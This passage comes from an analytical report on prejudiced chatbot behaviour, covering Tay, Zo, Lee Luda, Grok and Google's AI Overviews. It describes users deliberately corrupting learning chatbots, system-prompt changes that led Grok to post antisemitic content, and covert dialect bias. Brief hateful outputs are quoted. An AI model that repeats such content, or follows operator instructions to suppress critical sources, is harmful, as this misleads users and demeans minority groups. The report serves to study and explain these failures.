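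Twitter's figures also make the attack look less exceptional. Rivas and colleagues cite a later finding by the company that fewer than 1% of accounts were responsible for most reports of abuse. A hostile "subset of people" was thus a normal part of Twitter's population, and a chatbot that learns from every message gives such people more weight than their numbers warrant. Suppose 990 people send a chatbot one message each, and ten others send 50 each. The ten are 1% of the users but write about a third of the messages it learns from.

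Tay gave safe, prepared answers about Eric Garner, a Black man whom New York police had killed in 2014, so Microsoft had drawn up a list of sensitive topics. Evidently, the list either omitted the Holocaust or didn't work. Such a list also controls only what a chatbot posts about certain subjects. Rivas and colleagues argue that Tay needed a filter on what it learned, which would have checked each incoming message before it entered the training data.

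This kind of failure can also happen when nobody is trying to corrupt the system. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI researcher, compared Tay with IBM's Watson, which had begun to swear after it took in entries from Urban Dictionary, a slang website.

The two explanations are compatible. Organised users supplied much of the abuse, and Microsoft had released a chatbot that would learn from it, on a site known for abuse. Rivas and colleagues suggest that Tay might have done better on a well-moderated site such as GitHub or Stack Overflow, where programmers discuss code. Fewer racists would probably have talked to it there, but anyone who wanted to could still have exploited the same weakness.

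### XiaoIce's clean record

Microsoft was confident partly because XiaoIce, its Chinese companion chatbot, had by then reportedly held 40 million conversations without a major incident. XiaoIce also reused its users' messages, so learning from users does not inevitably lead to a scandal like Tay's.

The record is less reassuring than it sounds because it includes only incidents that became public. XiaoIce mostly talked to one person at a time. Santa Clara University's comparison of the two chatbots quotes a *New York Times* report that people often turned to XiaoIce when they had a broken heart or had lost a job. Someone in that position has little reason to test a chatbot with questions about genocide, or to publish the conversation. If one conversation in 100,000 had contained a prejudiced reply, there would have been 400 such conversations, most of them seen only by the user.

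Darrow (2017), in *Uh Oh*, counted XiaoIce's removal from QQ that year as another bot problem for Microsoft, but the complaint against XiaoIce was political and offers little evidence of how the bot treated minorities.

Microsoft put Tay back online once, by mistake, during a test on 30 March 2016. Tay tweeted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then got stuck repeating "You are too fast, please take a rest" to users several times a second, which filled the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft took it down again and made the account private. The company had promised to bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious users, but eventually released a different chatbot.

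### Zo and the blocked topics

Microsoft launched Zo in December 2016 on the messaging app Kik and later offered it on Facebook Messenger, GroupMe and other services. Like Tay, it was for teenagers. BuzzFeed News reported that Zo used the same underlying technology as Tay, though Microsoft called Zo more evolved. Its personality came from publicly available conversations and some private chats, though Microsoft did not say whose. Microsoft programmed Zo to avoid politics and religion.

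The avoidance worked only some of the time. Neowin recounts that when a BuzzFeed reporter sent Zo the name of politician Sarah Palin, Zo replied that it didn't discuss politics because people could say awful things. The reporter then asked what Zo thought about healthcare. Zo answered, in its fourth message, that most people practised "it" peacefully but that "the quaran is very violent". In the same conversation, Zo responded to the name Osama bin Laden by commenting on the intelligence work behind his capture.

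The reply about the Quran, including its spelling mistake, reads like a person's answer to a question about Islam. Zo may have retrieved or imitated a sentence from its stock of human conversations and attached it to the wrong question. If the block checked the user's message for religious topics, it would have let a question about healthcare through, and if it searched the reply for the word "Quran", it would have missed the misspelling. Microsoft did not explain what had happened, so this is a guess.

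The first report, by BuzzFeed, appeared no later than 3 July 2017, when a blog reposted it as *Microsoft's Chatbot Zo Calls The Quran Violent* (2017). BGR (2017) and other technology sites followed over the next two days. Zo had then been in use for about seven months, so detection took at most that long. It may have taken much less time, since nobody outside Microsoft knows when Zo first made such a remark.

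Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that it had taken action against this behaviour and that such replies were rare. If only one reply in 1,000 had been like this, whatever the subject, a reporter would have had about a 0.4% chance of getting one in the first four. The reporter could have got one by chance, and dull conversations with Zo would not have made the news. It seems more likely that the rate was low across all conversations but much higher for people who raised contentious subjects. Microsoft also said it had seen no coordinated attempt to corrupt Zo, so it could not explain these replies as it had explained Tay's. It kept Zo running, and said its concern about controversial answers was that they wouldn't encourage people to keep chatting.

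Blocking topics also made Zo treat religions unequally. The journalist Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin checked on Zo periodically for more than a year and reported in Quartz in July 2018 (the AI Incident Database holds a copy) that it refused to continue when a user mentioned the Middle East, the Quran or the Torah, even in a neutral or friendly way, but would talk about Christianity. The article called Zo politically correct "to the worst possible extreme".

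Zo's unequal blocking of religious topics was a covert form of social bias, in the sense used here. A Muslim teenager who mentioned the Quran and got a refusal could reasonably have concluded that Zo avoided all religion. Only someone who compared its replies about several religions, as Stuart-Ulin did, would have seen the difference. Microsoft had blocked religious topics before the BuzzFeed article, so it isn't clear how much of the unequal blocking was a reaction to it. Either way, a measure meant to prevent open insults made Zo treat Jewish and Muslim users worse than Christian ones.

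The blocks also covered only subjects that someone had thought of. In July 2017 Zo told a *Business Insider* reporter that Windows 10 was Microsoft's "latest attempt at Spyware". Microsoft withdrew Zo from one service after another between March and September 2019.

### Comparing Tay with Zo

Tay and Zo look like a natural experiment on the effect of an audience. The same company made both for the same age group with related technology. Tay posted to a public feed and made the news within a day, whereas Zo mostly chatted in private and its remarks took about seven months to make the news.

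Tay and Zo differed in too many other ways for audience alone to explain how quickly their bias was noticed. Tay had organised attackers and apparently Zo did not. Microsoft could learn from Tay's failure when it built Zo's filters, and Zo's known remarks were fewer and milder than Tay's. Users could also watch Tay pick up what they taught it, which encouraged mischief. On the other hand, journalists writing about Zo already had Tay as a reason to be suspicious, which may have sped up detection.

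Zo is also a weak stand-in for commercial use. It counts as public under this report's definition because anyone with a messaging app could ask it the same questions as BuzzFeed's reporter, even though only one person normally saw each reply. It posted on Twitter, Instagram and Facebook as well.

The comparison does support a narrower point, that a bad reply read by only one person can escape public notice until somebody with an audience goes looking. As of December 2016, Microsoft's longest chatbot conversation was one with Zo that ran to 1,229 turns over almost ten hours. If Zo had made a prejudiced remark partway through, that user could easily have been the only person to see it.

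### Lee Luda and the private chats

Scatter Lab launched Lee Luda, also written Iruda, on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. Luda had the persona of a 20-year-old female student and attracted more than 750,000 users in three weeks. The Korea Times (2021) reported that over 80% of them were teenagers.

Luda's sentences came from KakaoTalk, the most popular messaging app in South Korea. Users had given their message histories to two other Scatter Lab apps, Text At and Science of Love, which analysed the emotions in their chats. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission later found that the company had trained Luda's model on about 9.4 billion sentences from some 600,000 people, or nearly 16,000 each on average. Early press reports differed, with the Korea Times giving 100 billion messages and the South China Morning Post 10 billion conversations. The larger figure may be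 a mistranslation, because Korean has a single word for 100 million and expresses 10 billion as a hundred of those.

Besides training Luda on these chats, Scatter Lab built a response database of about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties, as Jo explains in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. Luda answered each message by selecting one of these sentences, so users read what real women had written to other people in unrelated conversations.

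That explains why Luda could sound so natural. It may also explain why, according to an account in the AI Incident Database, Luda sometimes replied with people's names, addresses and bank account numbers.

Luda gave some offensive answers to questions about minorities. Buaeri's *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended* reports that it called lesbians "disgusting" and used similar language about Black people and about subway seats reserved for pregnant women. When asked about being disabled, it said that disabled people had to die. The first public complaints had been about users sexually harassing Luda. Choi's *'Female College Student AI' Iruda Faces Homophobia Controversy* reports that on 9 January 2021 Lee Jae-woong, the founder of the internet company Daum, spoke out, and that some experts called for the service to end. A day later, Choi's *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk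 Chat Collection?* described an online campaign for suspension that was growing after it emerged that Scatter Lab had used chats from its other services. Scatter Lab suspended Luda on 11 January, 19 days after the launch.

Luda's conversations were private, like most of Zo's. Its faults became known quickly anyway because it had hundreds of thousands of users, any of whom could ask the same questions, and its answers were short enough to share.

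Sources disagree about how much these users shaped the replies. *Foul-mouthed chatbot Luda brings belated lesson in AI ethics* describes people swapping tips on how to "educate" Luda with abusive language and reports that the system learned from their chats. If it did, Luda picked up abuse from users much as Tay had. This does not fit well with the commission's account, in which Luda picked its replies from a fixed store of old sentences. Such a chatbot can't repeat a new insult from a user, although a determined user can steer the conversation until a bad sentence from the store comes up. The commission had investigated for about 100 days, so its account of the database deserves more trust, but it was looking into privacy and had no particular reason to find out whether live chats also had some influence.

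### Why the word filter missed the replies

Scatter Lab had tried to prevent this. In its apology, the company said it had immediately filtered any discriminatory terms or hateful expressions it discovered during beta testing, the trial period before the launch. After the complaints, it was adding newly discovered expressions to the filter. A filter built this way contains only what somebody has already noticed, and 750,000 users will ask about things the testers never thought of.

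A longer list would not have solved the problem, because many of the offensive replies contained no offensive words. "Disgusting" is usually a harmless reply, but it became an insult when the user's question named a group of people. The following invented examples show where a list of slurs fails.

| Subject of the user's message | Stored reply | Does a list of slurs block it? | Is it discriminatory? |
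|---|---|---|---|
| A cockroach in the kitchen | "Disgusting" | No | No |
| Lesbians | "Disgusting" | No | Yes |
| A noisy neighbour | A slur for foreigners | Yes | Yes |

Reading the whole database in advance would not have helped much either. At five seconds a sentence, one person would need about 67 years of full-time work to read 100 million sentences, and would still have approved "disgusting". Scatter Lab could have blocked the word, but that would also have blocked harmless uses, such as a complaint about cockroaches. It could have had Luda refuse every message that mentioned lesbians, which is roughly what Microsoft did with Zo and the Quran. A better filter would have judged the question and the reply together, as a person reading the conversation does.

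The same reasoning makes it hard to say where Luda's prejudice came from. Some of the women in the database probably wrote hateful things about minorities, since 100 million private sentences are likely to include plenty of prejudice. But a woman who typed "disgusting" may have been describing a spider. In that case the bias arose when the model matched her sentence to a question about lesbians. The model may have learned that match from other people's chats, or simply selected a poor match.

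Luda offered an unusual chance to find out, because its sentences existed word for word in a database. An investigator could in principle have looked up each offensive reply and read the message it originally answered. On 15 January, however, Scatter Lab decided to discard both the database and the conversation model once the official investigations were over, which was good news for the people whose chats were in the database (Koo, *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*).

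### Penalties for the data, not the insults

The commission opened its investigation on 12 January 2021 and announced its decision on 28 April. It found eight violations of the Personal Information Protection Act and ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won (then about $92,900), or about 172 won (15 US cents) for each person whose chats the company had used. Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) breaks the total down into a surcharge of 55.5 million won and an administrative fine of 47.8 million. This was the first time the South Korean government had penalised a company for the indiscriminate use of personal information in AI.

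The main issue was consent. People who logged in to Text At or Science of Love accepted terms that mentioned "new service development". Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* summarises the commission's view that users could not have guessed from this phrase that their messages would go into a chatbot. The company had also collected information about some 200,000 children under 14 without their parents' permission, and had trained the model without deleting or encrypting names, phone numbers and addresses.

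That last finding is hard to reconcile with Scatter Lab's apology, in which the company said it had removed names, email addresses and all numbers. The company may have cleaned the response database but not the training data. Luda reportedly gave out bank account numbers, though, which suggests that if the company did clean the database, it missed some.

Scatter Lab had also posted AI models on GitHub together with 1,431 KakaoTalk sentences, which contained 22 first names and 34 locations. Cho reports in *Apology from 'Iruda' Developer After 5 Days of Controversy* that the company admitted it had not protected this material properly. Anyone could have read the sentences from October 2019, but they stayed online until January 2021, the month of the scandal, which suggests that public access does little to expose a fault if nobody has a reason to look.

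The case was about the rights of the people who had written the sentences. None of the eight violations concerned discrimination, and Luda's insults to lesbians, Black people and disabled people did not affect the penalty.

The civil case was similar. About 400 people filed a suit in early 2021, according to The Korea Herald's *AI chatbot mired in legal dispute over data collection* (2021). Scatter Lab argued that it had anonymized the data sufficiently and that training a chatbot was scientific research, for which the law does not require consent. On 12 June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court rejected both arguments, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains in *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*. It awarded affected users between 100,000 and 400,000 won each, at most about $290. Scatter Lab appealed, Lee (2025) reported in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in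 data-breach lawsuit*. No ruling on the appeal seems to have been reported by early December 2026.

### The relaunch

Scatter Lab later brought Luda back. Its in-house lawyer, Ha Joo-young, told The Korea Herald that the company "could not afford another mistake". Moon (2025), in *This is the AI chatbot captivating 1 million Korean teens*, quotes Ha as saying that Scatter Lab had created new anonymisation processes, brought in outside experts and redefined the product. Better anonymisation deals with the privacy violations, but it would not stop a chatbot from matching "disgusting" to a question about lesbians, since the word identifies nobody. Whether the new Luda was less likely to do so depends on how it chose or wrote its replies, which is not clear from Ha's remarks.

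The company has since had more success with Zeta, an app where people aged 14 and over chat with invented characters. It passed two million users within a year. When a reporter tried it for Asia Economy's *Mainly Used by Teens and Young Adults* in April 2025, profanity and vulgar language were rampant.

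## Replies shaped by instructions and live web content: Grok and Google's AI Overviews

Tay changed within a day because it kept learning from its users. Most chatbots today don't learn during a conversation, and their parameters stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. Their behaviour can still change overnight, because each reply also depends on the system prompt and on any text the program fetches while answering, such as web pages or other people's posts. In July 2025 Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, praised Hitler after a change to its instructions. In August 2026 Google's search page gave instructions for calling for help to people who said they were alone with an African or an Indian. In both cases people disagreed about whether the training data had caused the replies.

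### Three inputs to one reply

Before the model starts writing, the program joins the system prompt, the fetched text and the conversation into a single text. If s stands for the system prompt, r for the fetched text and u for the user's messages, the probability of the next word w is

q(w | s, r, u)

Training determines q, how the model responds to any given combination of the three inputs. The operator writes the instructions, s. Strangers may write much of r, the pages or posts the program finds.

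Pretraining teaches a model to continue both a neo-Nazi's forum post and a nurse's blog. Post-training then makes hateful text very unlikely in the kinds of conversation it covers, but it doesn't erase what the model has learned. The model needs some of that knowledge to recognise an antisemitic joke and refuse to repeat it. If new instructions or hostile posts create a situation that post-training covered poorly, the model can produce hateful text again.

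An instruction and the content of a thread can together make a hateful reply much more likely than either would alone. In an invented example, the odds of a hateful reply are 1 to 100,000 in ordinary use. An instruction to match the tone of the conversation multiplies the odds by 50, and a thread full of hateful posts multiplies them by 100. If the two effects are independent, together they multiply the odds by 5,000, making them 1 to 20.

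| Instruction to match the tone | Hateful posts in the thread | Hateful replies per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1 |
| Yes | No | 50 |
| No | Yes | 100 |
| Yes | Yes | About 4,760 |

A developer who tried the new instruction on 500 friendly questions would probably see nothing wrong. The real effects are unlikely to be independent. An instruction to match the tone should do the most harm where the tone is already hateful, so the last row could be worse than shown.

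### Grok's earlier incidents

xAI launched Grok in November 2023. X users can tag it in a post, and it often answers with a public post of under 450 characters. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, a review for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, describes three incidents that came before the one in July.

In February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X and told it to show its reasoning. The reasoning included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed a colleague for adding the instruction and said the company had removed it as soon as users pointed it out.

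In May, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, animals or taxes. When one user asked whether a pitcher's reported pay was accurate, Grok didn't mention baseball and called the genocide claim "highly debated", though it added that South African courts had described it as imagined. On 15 May xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub and to stop employees from changing them without review.

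That explanation fits the replies well. Prejudiced training text could make a model repeat a false claim about South Africa when asked about the country, but it probably wouldn't explain why a model would bring up the claim when asked about baseball, or why it would do so only for a short time.

The third incident, also in mid-May, is harder to explain. Grok replied that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust, because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". Grok attributed this reply to a programming error. An instruction about South Africa doesn't obviously lead to doubts about the Holocaust, unless the modification was broader than xAI described.

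### Sixteen hours in July

On 21 June 2025 Musk asked X users for "divisive facts" to use in training Grok, by which he meant statements that were politically incorrect but true. Many of the replies were false, including claims that second-hand smoke doesn't exist and that Michelle Obama is a man. It isn't clear whether xAI had trained Grok on any of these replies by July.

The changes to Grok's instructions are better documented. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's later statement at length, and Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), a report by the broadcaster NPR, describes an earlier change. Together with Czopek's times, converted here from Eastern to Pacific, they give this sequence:

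| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 4 July | Musk announces that xAI has improved Grok "significantly" |
| Sunday 6 July | xAI tells Grok to treat viewpoints from the media as biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they are "well substantiated" |
| Monday 7 July, about 11 p.m. | A software update brings a set of old instructions back into use |
| Tuesday 8 July, morning | xAI notices the replies and starts to investigate |
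| Tuesday, about 3 p.m. | The 16 hours end, and Grok calls its earlier posts "an unacceptable error" |
| Tuesday, about 4 p.m. | The Grok account says that it is removing posts |
| Wednesday 9 July | Musk blames users' prompts, and Grok 4 replaces Grok 3 |
| Late Friday 11 July | xAI apologises and explains the cause |

The 3 p.m. entry comes from adding 16 hours to xAI's starting time. This matches NPR's observation that Grok seemed to stop writing public text answers on Tuesday afternoon. It then produced only images for a while before stopping that too. If "morning" in xAI's statement means Pacific time, at least three hours passed between the company noticing the problem and disabling the chatbot.

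The best-known posts began with an X account under the name Cindy Steinberg, which Czopek describes as a troll account. It had called children killed by floods at a Christian summer camp in Texas "future fascists". Grok claimed that a woman in a video screenshot was the account's owner, pointed to the surname and added "every damn time", a phrase from an antisemitic meme about Jewish names. The woman seems to have had nothing to do with the account. NPR found what appears to be the same video, posted on TikTok in 2021, four years before the floods.

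Andrew Torba, who founded Gab, a network popular with extremists, shared the exchange approvingly. Under his post, someone asked Grok which 20th-century figure could best handle "this problem". Grok answered "Adolf Hitler, no question" and, when another user asked why, described camps and the removal of rights. It called itself MechaHitler, after a character in the video game *Wolfenstein*, and neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust.

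According to Maginative (2025), Poland said it would complain to the European Commission about other Grok posts that insulted Polish politicians, and Turkey blocked some of the chatbot's content over an insult to President Erdoğan.

### Three explanations in four days

Musk's first explanation, on 9 July, was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". This accounts for the posts that neo-Nazis asked for, but not for those that, as Engadget reported, included Nazi references without any prompting. The user who asked about a historical figure wanted a particular answer but left Grok to supply the name. Grok therefore had to infer what the user was hinting at, unlike Tay when it repeated a user's sentence.

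xAI's statement two days later blamed the old instructions. To find the harmful lines, the company ran *ablations*, experiments in which researchers remove one part of a system at a time and see whether the behaviour changes. They identified three. One told Grok to "tell it like it is" without fear of offending politically correct people, another to reflect the "tone, context and language" of a post, and the last to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its values and to reinforce hate speech already present in a thread. The company said it had deleted the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

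NPR and others had suspected the line about politically incorrect claims that xAI added on Sunday and removed on Tuesday, but it is not one of the three. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that the revised prompt contained a very similar line, though it now required empirical evidence "rather than anecdotal claims". If that line alone had caused the posts, restoring it should have risked more of them. This is weak evidence in xAI's favour, because the revised prompt also included instructions for handling provocation and the model had changed by then.

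The Decoder reports that xAI blamed the prompt rather than the underlying language model. Musk seemed to contradict this on 12 July, within about a day of the apology, in a post that Maginative reproduces. Musk said it was surprisingly hard to avoid both left-wing extremes and MechaHitler, and that several hours of work on the system prompt had revealed "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". A foundation model is the general model on which a chatbot is built. Musk expected the next one, V7, to be much better. A day later Musk added that the internet holds far more left-wing nonsense than right-wing nonsense, with little in the middle, because the right "doesn't write very much". Whether or not the political claim is true, this is the mechanism described earlier, in which a corpus weights people by how much they publish.

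If the instructions were the cause, the posts should have begun with Monday night's update and stopped once xAI removed the lines. The timing and the ablations both fit this. The posts Czopek quotes from the episode are all from 8 July, but they are a selection, so milder ones may have appeared after Sunday's change. If the foundation model was the cause, similar material should appear under other instructions too, and rewording the prompt should only replace one kind of bad reply with another. Grok's replies expressing doubt about the Holocaust in May support the first prediction, unless the unauthorised instruction prompted them. Musk's hours of editing support the second, but he published no results and was promoting the next model in the same post.

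The two explanations are compatible. An ablation changes the instructions but not the model, so it can show that a line was needed to produce the posts without ruling out a role for training. The three lines don't mention any ethnic group or contain the phrase "every damn time", so Grok must have learned the meme in training, which included posts from X, or read it in nearby posts. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models start from unfiltered online text, and that the new instructions seem to have encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic parts of it.

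A fairly inexpensive experiment would help separate the causes. Researchers could give several companies' models the three lines and the same hateful threads, then count the antisemitic replies. If all the models failed about equally often, researchers would have little reason to single out Grok's training. If Grok failed much more often, its training data or its post-training would be at fault, and researchers would need to do further work to tell which. Outsiders know little about either because, as The Decoder notes, xAI published its system prompts but hardly anything about its training data or alignment methods.

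Instructions and training are also hard to separate because training can influence what a model looks up. The Decoder describes records of Grok 4's reasoning in which the model searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on immigration, abortion and the Middle East. xAI said it would correct this in the model itself. If training caused this behavior, it determined which text Grok fetched, and that text could affect the answer.

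### Google and the people one might be alone with

AI Overviews are the AI-written answers that Google places above its search results. According to Common Sense Media's *Google Search*, they combine information from pages across the web and cite their sources, and users can't switch them off. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected results for 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026. They put the reach of AI Overviews at more than two billion users, some of whom may not realise that AI wrote the answer.

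On 20 August 2026, Tangermann and Christian confirmed a Reddit user's discovery for the technology site Futurism (*Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice"*, 2026). When they searched for "I'm alone with an African", Google's AI Overview advised anyone in danger or feeling unsafe to lock the door, move somewhere safe and call the emergency services. It included the caveat that being alone with someone "is only a concern if you feel threatened or uncomfortable", then gave more safety advice. The result for an Indian was similar. For a Briton, the overview suggested offering tea and talking about the weather (Drecksler, *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews*, 2026).

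Others got similar results with other groups. Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim* describes screenshots in which the overview about being alone with a Muslim included advice to leave or call 911 if the user felt unsafe, while the one about an Israeli described the person as "an individual, just like anyone else". Mitra (2026), in *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query*, reproduced the warning about a Muslim but got nothing similar for "christian" or "hindu". Mitra, who researches information retrieval, cautioned that other people were getting different results, probably because Google's answers vary with place, time and user, and possibly because the model's output is partly random.

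French users took up the test on 23 August, after the comedian Alicia C'est Tout posted a video of two searches. Saliou (2026), in *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude*, reports that for a woman alone with an Italian, the overview recommended enjoying the Italian charm while listening to her intuition if she didn't feel safe. For a woman alone with an Algerian, it gave police phone numbers in its second sentence. *Avec un Marocain, Google conseille la police* (2026) reports the same contrast between a Moroccan and a Spaniard in AI Mode, Google's more conversational search service. There were exceptions, including a search about a Haitian that produced a reply saying nationality made no difference (Hajdari, 2026, *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian*).

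A pair of screenshots is weak evidence when replies vary. If the warning appeared at random in half of all searches, whatever the group, one in four people who searched once about an Italian and once about an Algerian would see it only for the Algerian, and that is the result people would share. Another one in four would see it only for the Italian. Several news organisations ran their own tests and also found that Western nationalities were treated better. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but nobody can estimate the size of the difference from screenshots.

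### A safety flag, the model or the web pages

Google replied on X on 20 August that results for such searches "aren't what they should be". It said that it was working on improvements, that results varied a lot between searches, and that the warnings weren't unique to any one group. According to Drecksler, Google also told Futurism that the word "alone" had set off a safety flag.

A flag of this kind would make sense, since someone who types "I'm alone with" a person may be in danger. It would also explain why a search about someone from Virginia Beach, an American city, still produced a warning after Google had begun its repairs. But the search about the Briton also included "alone", and that user got advice about tea, so something else in the system must have caused the different replies about the Briton and the African. The model may have rated how threatening the whole phrase sounded,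 using associations between nationality and danger that it had learned from text.

Retrieved pages are the other possible cause, and Google had blamed them in a case a few weeks earlier. In July, users complained that the overview treated wanting only a white doctor differently from wanting only a Black doctor when asked whether each was acceptable. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026) quotes Google's reply that the response seemed to be "picking up particular web pages for this specific search". Google pointed out that Gemini, its standalone chatbot, did not answer that way. That difference suggests that the overview's response came from the search results or the search page's own instructions.

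In August the same comparison supported the opposite conclusion. Saliou repeated the test on Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and found that all three favoured the Western nationalities tested over several African ones, to varying degrees. All three also presented Roma people as dangerous, Gemini in response to the bare statement and ChatGPT and Claude only when asked directly. Imperatrice (2026), in *« Je suis avec un Algérien »*, also ran the experiment on several models for the technology site Numerama. Because three companies' chatbots shared the pattern, a fault peculiar to Google's search results can't be the whole explanation. A shared prejudice in their training text is more likely, although some of the chatbots may also have searched the web.

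AI Overviews had also become less like summaries. In June, *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal* (Mehta, 2026) described how the phrase "you mean a lot to me" drew an affectionate reply instead of a summary of search results. "I'm alone with an African" is likewise more a remark than a question, and few web pages answer it. With so little to summarise, the model probably relied more on what it had learned in training.

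Researchers could test this by comparing each overview with the pages it links to. ADM+S, an Australian research centre, collected both for searches about conspiracy theories in January 2026. If the pages linked under the reply about an Algerian didn't mention danger, the warning must have come from the model or from Google's safety rules. This comparison would be difficult now because the scandal has changed the pages. Islam Channel reports that the overview later described being alone with a Muslim as "completely normal, safe" and mentioned the controversy. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from news articles the system retrieved, rather than from a repair by Google.

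The repairs were also uneven. Drecksler writes that nationality searches became neutral after Futurism contacted Google, yet the French searches still gave warnings on 23 August. By 26 August, HuffPost found that the same prompts produced requests for context or generic replies. On 2 October, Life.ru's *С белорусом — отдыхать, с аварцем — искать полицию* (2026) reported the problem again in Russian. The overview suggested pleasant ways to pass the time with a Belarusian, but for an Avar, a member of a mostly Muslim people from the Caucasus, it advised assessing the threat and finding a crowded place. Life.ru receives money from the Russian government, and its report needs independent confirmation. If the report is right, Google had corrected particular phrases or languages but not the association between ethnic groups and danger.

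### How much to blame on training data

When the effects of two causes multiply, the blame for a reply can't be divided between the data and the prompt, say 70% to one and 30% to the other. In the invented example above, each cause is responsible for nearly all the harm, in the sense that little would occur without it. Removing the instruction to match the tone would prevent about 98% of the hateful replies in hateful threads, and so would cleaning the training data well enough to cut the original odds by a factor of 50.

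Different features of a reply can still be matched to different causes. In the "white genocide" episode, the instruction explains both the subject and the timing, so the training data probably had little to do with it. In July 2025, the instructions explain why Grok changed that week. Its training, perhaps together with the posts it was reading, explains why an instruction to be blunt and match the tone led to a meme about Jewish surnames. In the August 2026 case, Google's safety flag may explain why the overview listed emergency numbers at all. The training data is the most likely reason that it gave those numbers for Algerians but mentioned charm for Italians, though the evidence for this is indirect.

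The companies are still responsible for these replies. xAI chose Grok's training data, wrote its instructions and let it read hostile threads before replying in public. Google gave the top of its search page to a model that responds to remarks as a chatbot would. Although Google could not control the content of the web, it could have tested searches on a list of nationalities before users saw the results.

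## Bias that remains after safety training

Grok and Google's AI Overviews showed open prejudice when new instructions or odd searches put them in situations their post-training did not cover well. Post-training usually stops a chatbot that is asked for its opinion of an ethnic group from insulting the group, but the chatbot may still treat members of that group worse. Researchers have tested for this by signalling the group through a dialect, a first name or a list of words instead of naming it.

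### What human feedback changes

A common way to stop offensive replies is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare replies to the same message and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices and gives any reply y a score, r(y). Developers then adjust the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If the adjustment worked perfectly, the new probability of a reply would be

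q′(y) = q(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here q(y) is the old probability, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any two replies a and b to the same message, it follows that

q′(a)/q′(b) = q(a)/q(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

The balance between two replies therefore changes only if their scores differ. Suppose a careers chatbot suggests a warehouse job to 60% of people who write in one dialect and an office job to the other 40%, with the shares reversed for people who write in another dialect. It also answers one message in 1,000 with a slur. If raters mark the slur down by 7β, its rate falls to about one in a million. But a rater who reads a polite suggestion of warehouse work has no reason to mark it down, so both suggestions get the same score and the 60/40 split remains.

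Real training only approximates this formula, and what a model learns from one kind of message can carry over to others. The raters also have prejudices, as *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) points out. If they slightly prefer the warehouse suggestion for one group, training will widen the gap between groups.

### The same tweet in two dialects

The best-known evidence that a bias can survive this training comes from *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, published in *Nature* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave language models tweets in African American English and standard American English, adapting a method in which sociolinguists play recordings in two dialects and ask listeners to judge the speakers. One set paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with standard English translations.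 In one pair, bad dreams "be feelin too real" in the original and "feel too real" in the translation. Another set had 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect, a looser but more realistic comparison, since people who write differently often write about different things. The two sets gave similar results.

The researchers put each tweet into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability of various adjectives as the next word. For the matched tweets, an adjective's score is the average over all pairs of

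log [P(adjective | African American English) / P(adjective | standard English)]

A positive score means that the model links the adjective more with African American English, even though nothing in the sentence mentions race. If "lazy" had a probability of 0.2% after the original tweet and 0.1% after the translation, that pair would contribute log 2, or about 0.69.

The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies in which Americans picked the five words that best described an ethnic group. In 1933, participants most often chose "lazy", "ignorant", "musical", "religious" and "stupid" for African Americans. By 2012 the list was "loud", "loyal", "musical", "religious" and "aggressive". Hofmann and colleagues also asked the models directly about African Americans, and compared the two sets of answers. Their preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's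 character, employability, and criminality* (2024), lists the strongest associations:

| Model | Human feedback? | When asked about African Americans | When shown African American English |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | No | radical, passionate, musical, artistic, ambitious | dirty, ignorant, rude, stupid, lazy |
| GPT-3 | No | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy |
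| GPT-3.5 | Yes | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4 | Yes | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

The dialect associations most resembled those recorded in 1933 and were on average even more negative. Most models' direct answers were more favourable than any recorded in the human studies. Hofmann and colleagues call the direct answers overt stereotypes and the dialect associations covert ones, which is close to how this report uses the terms.

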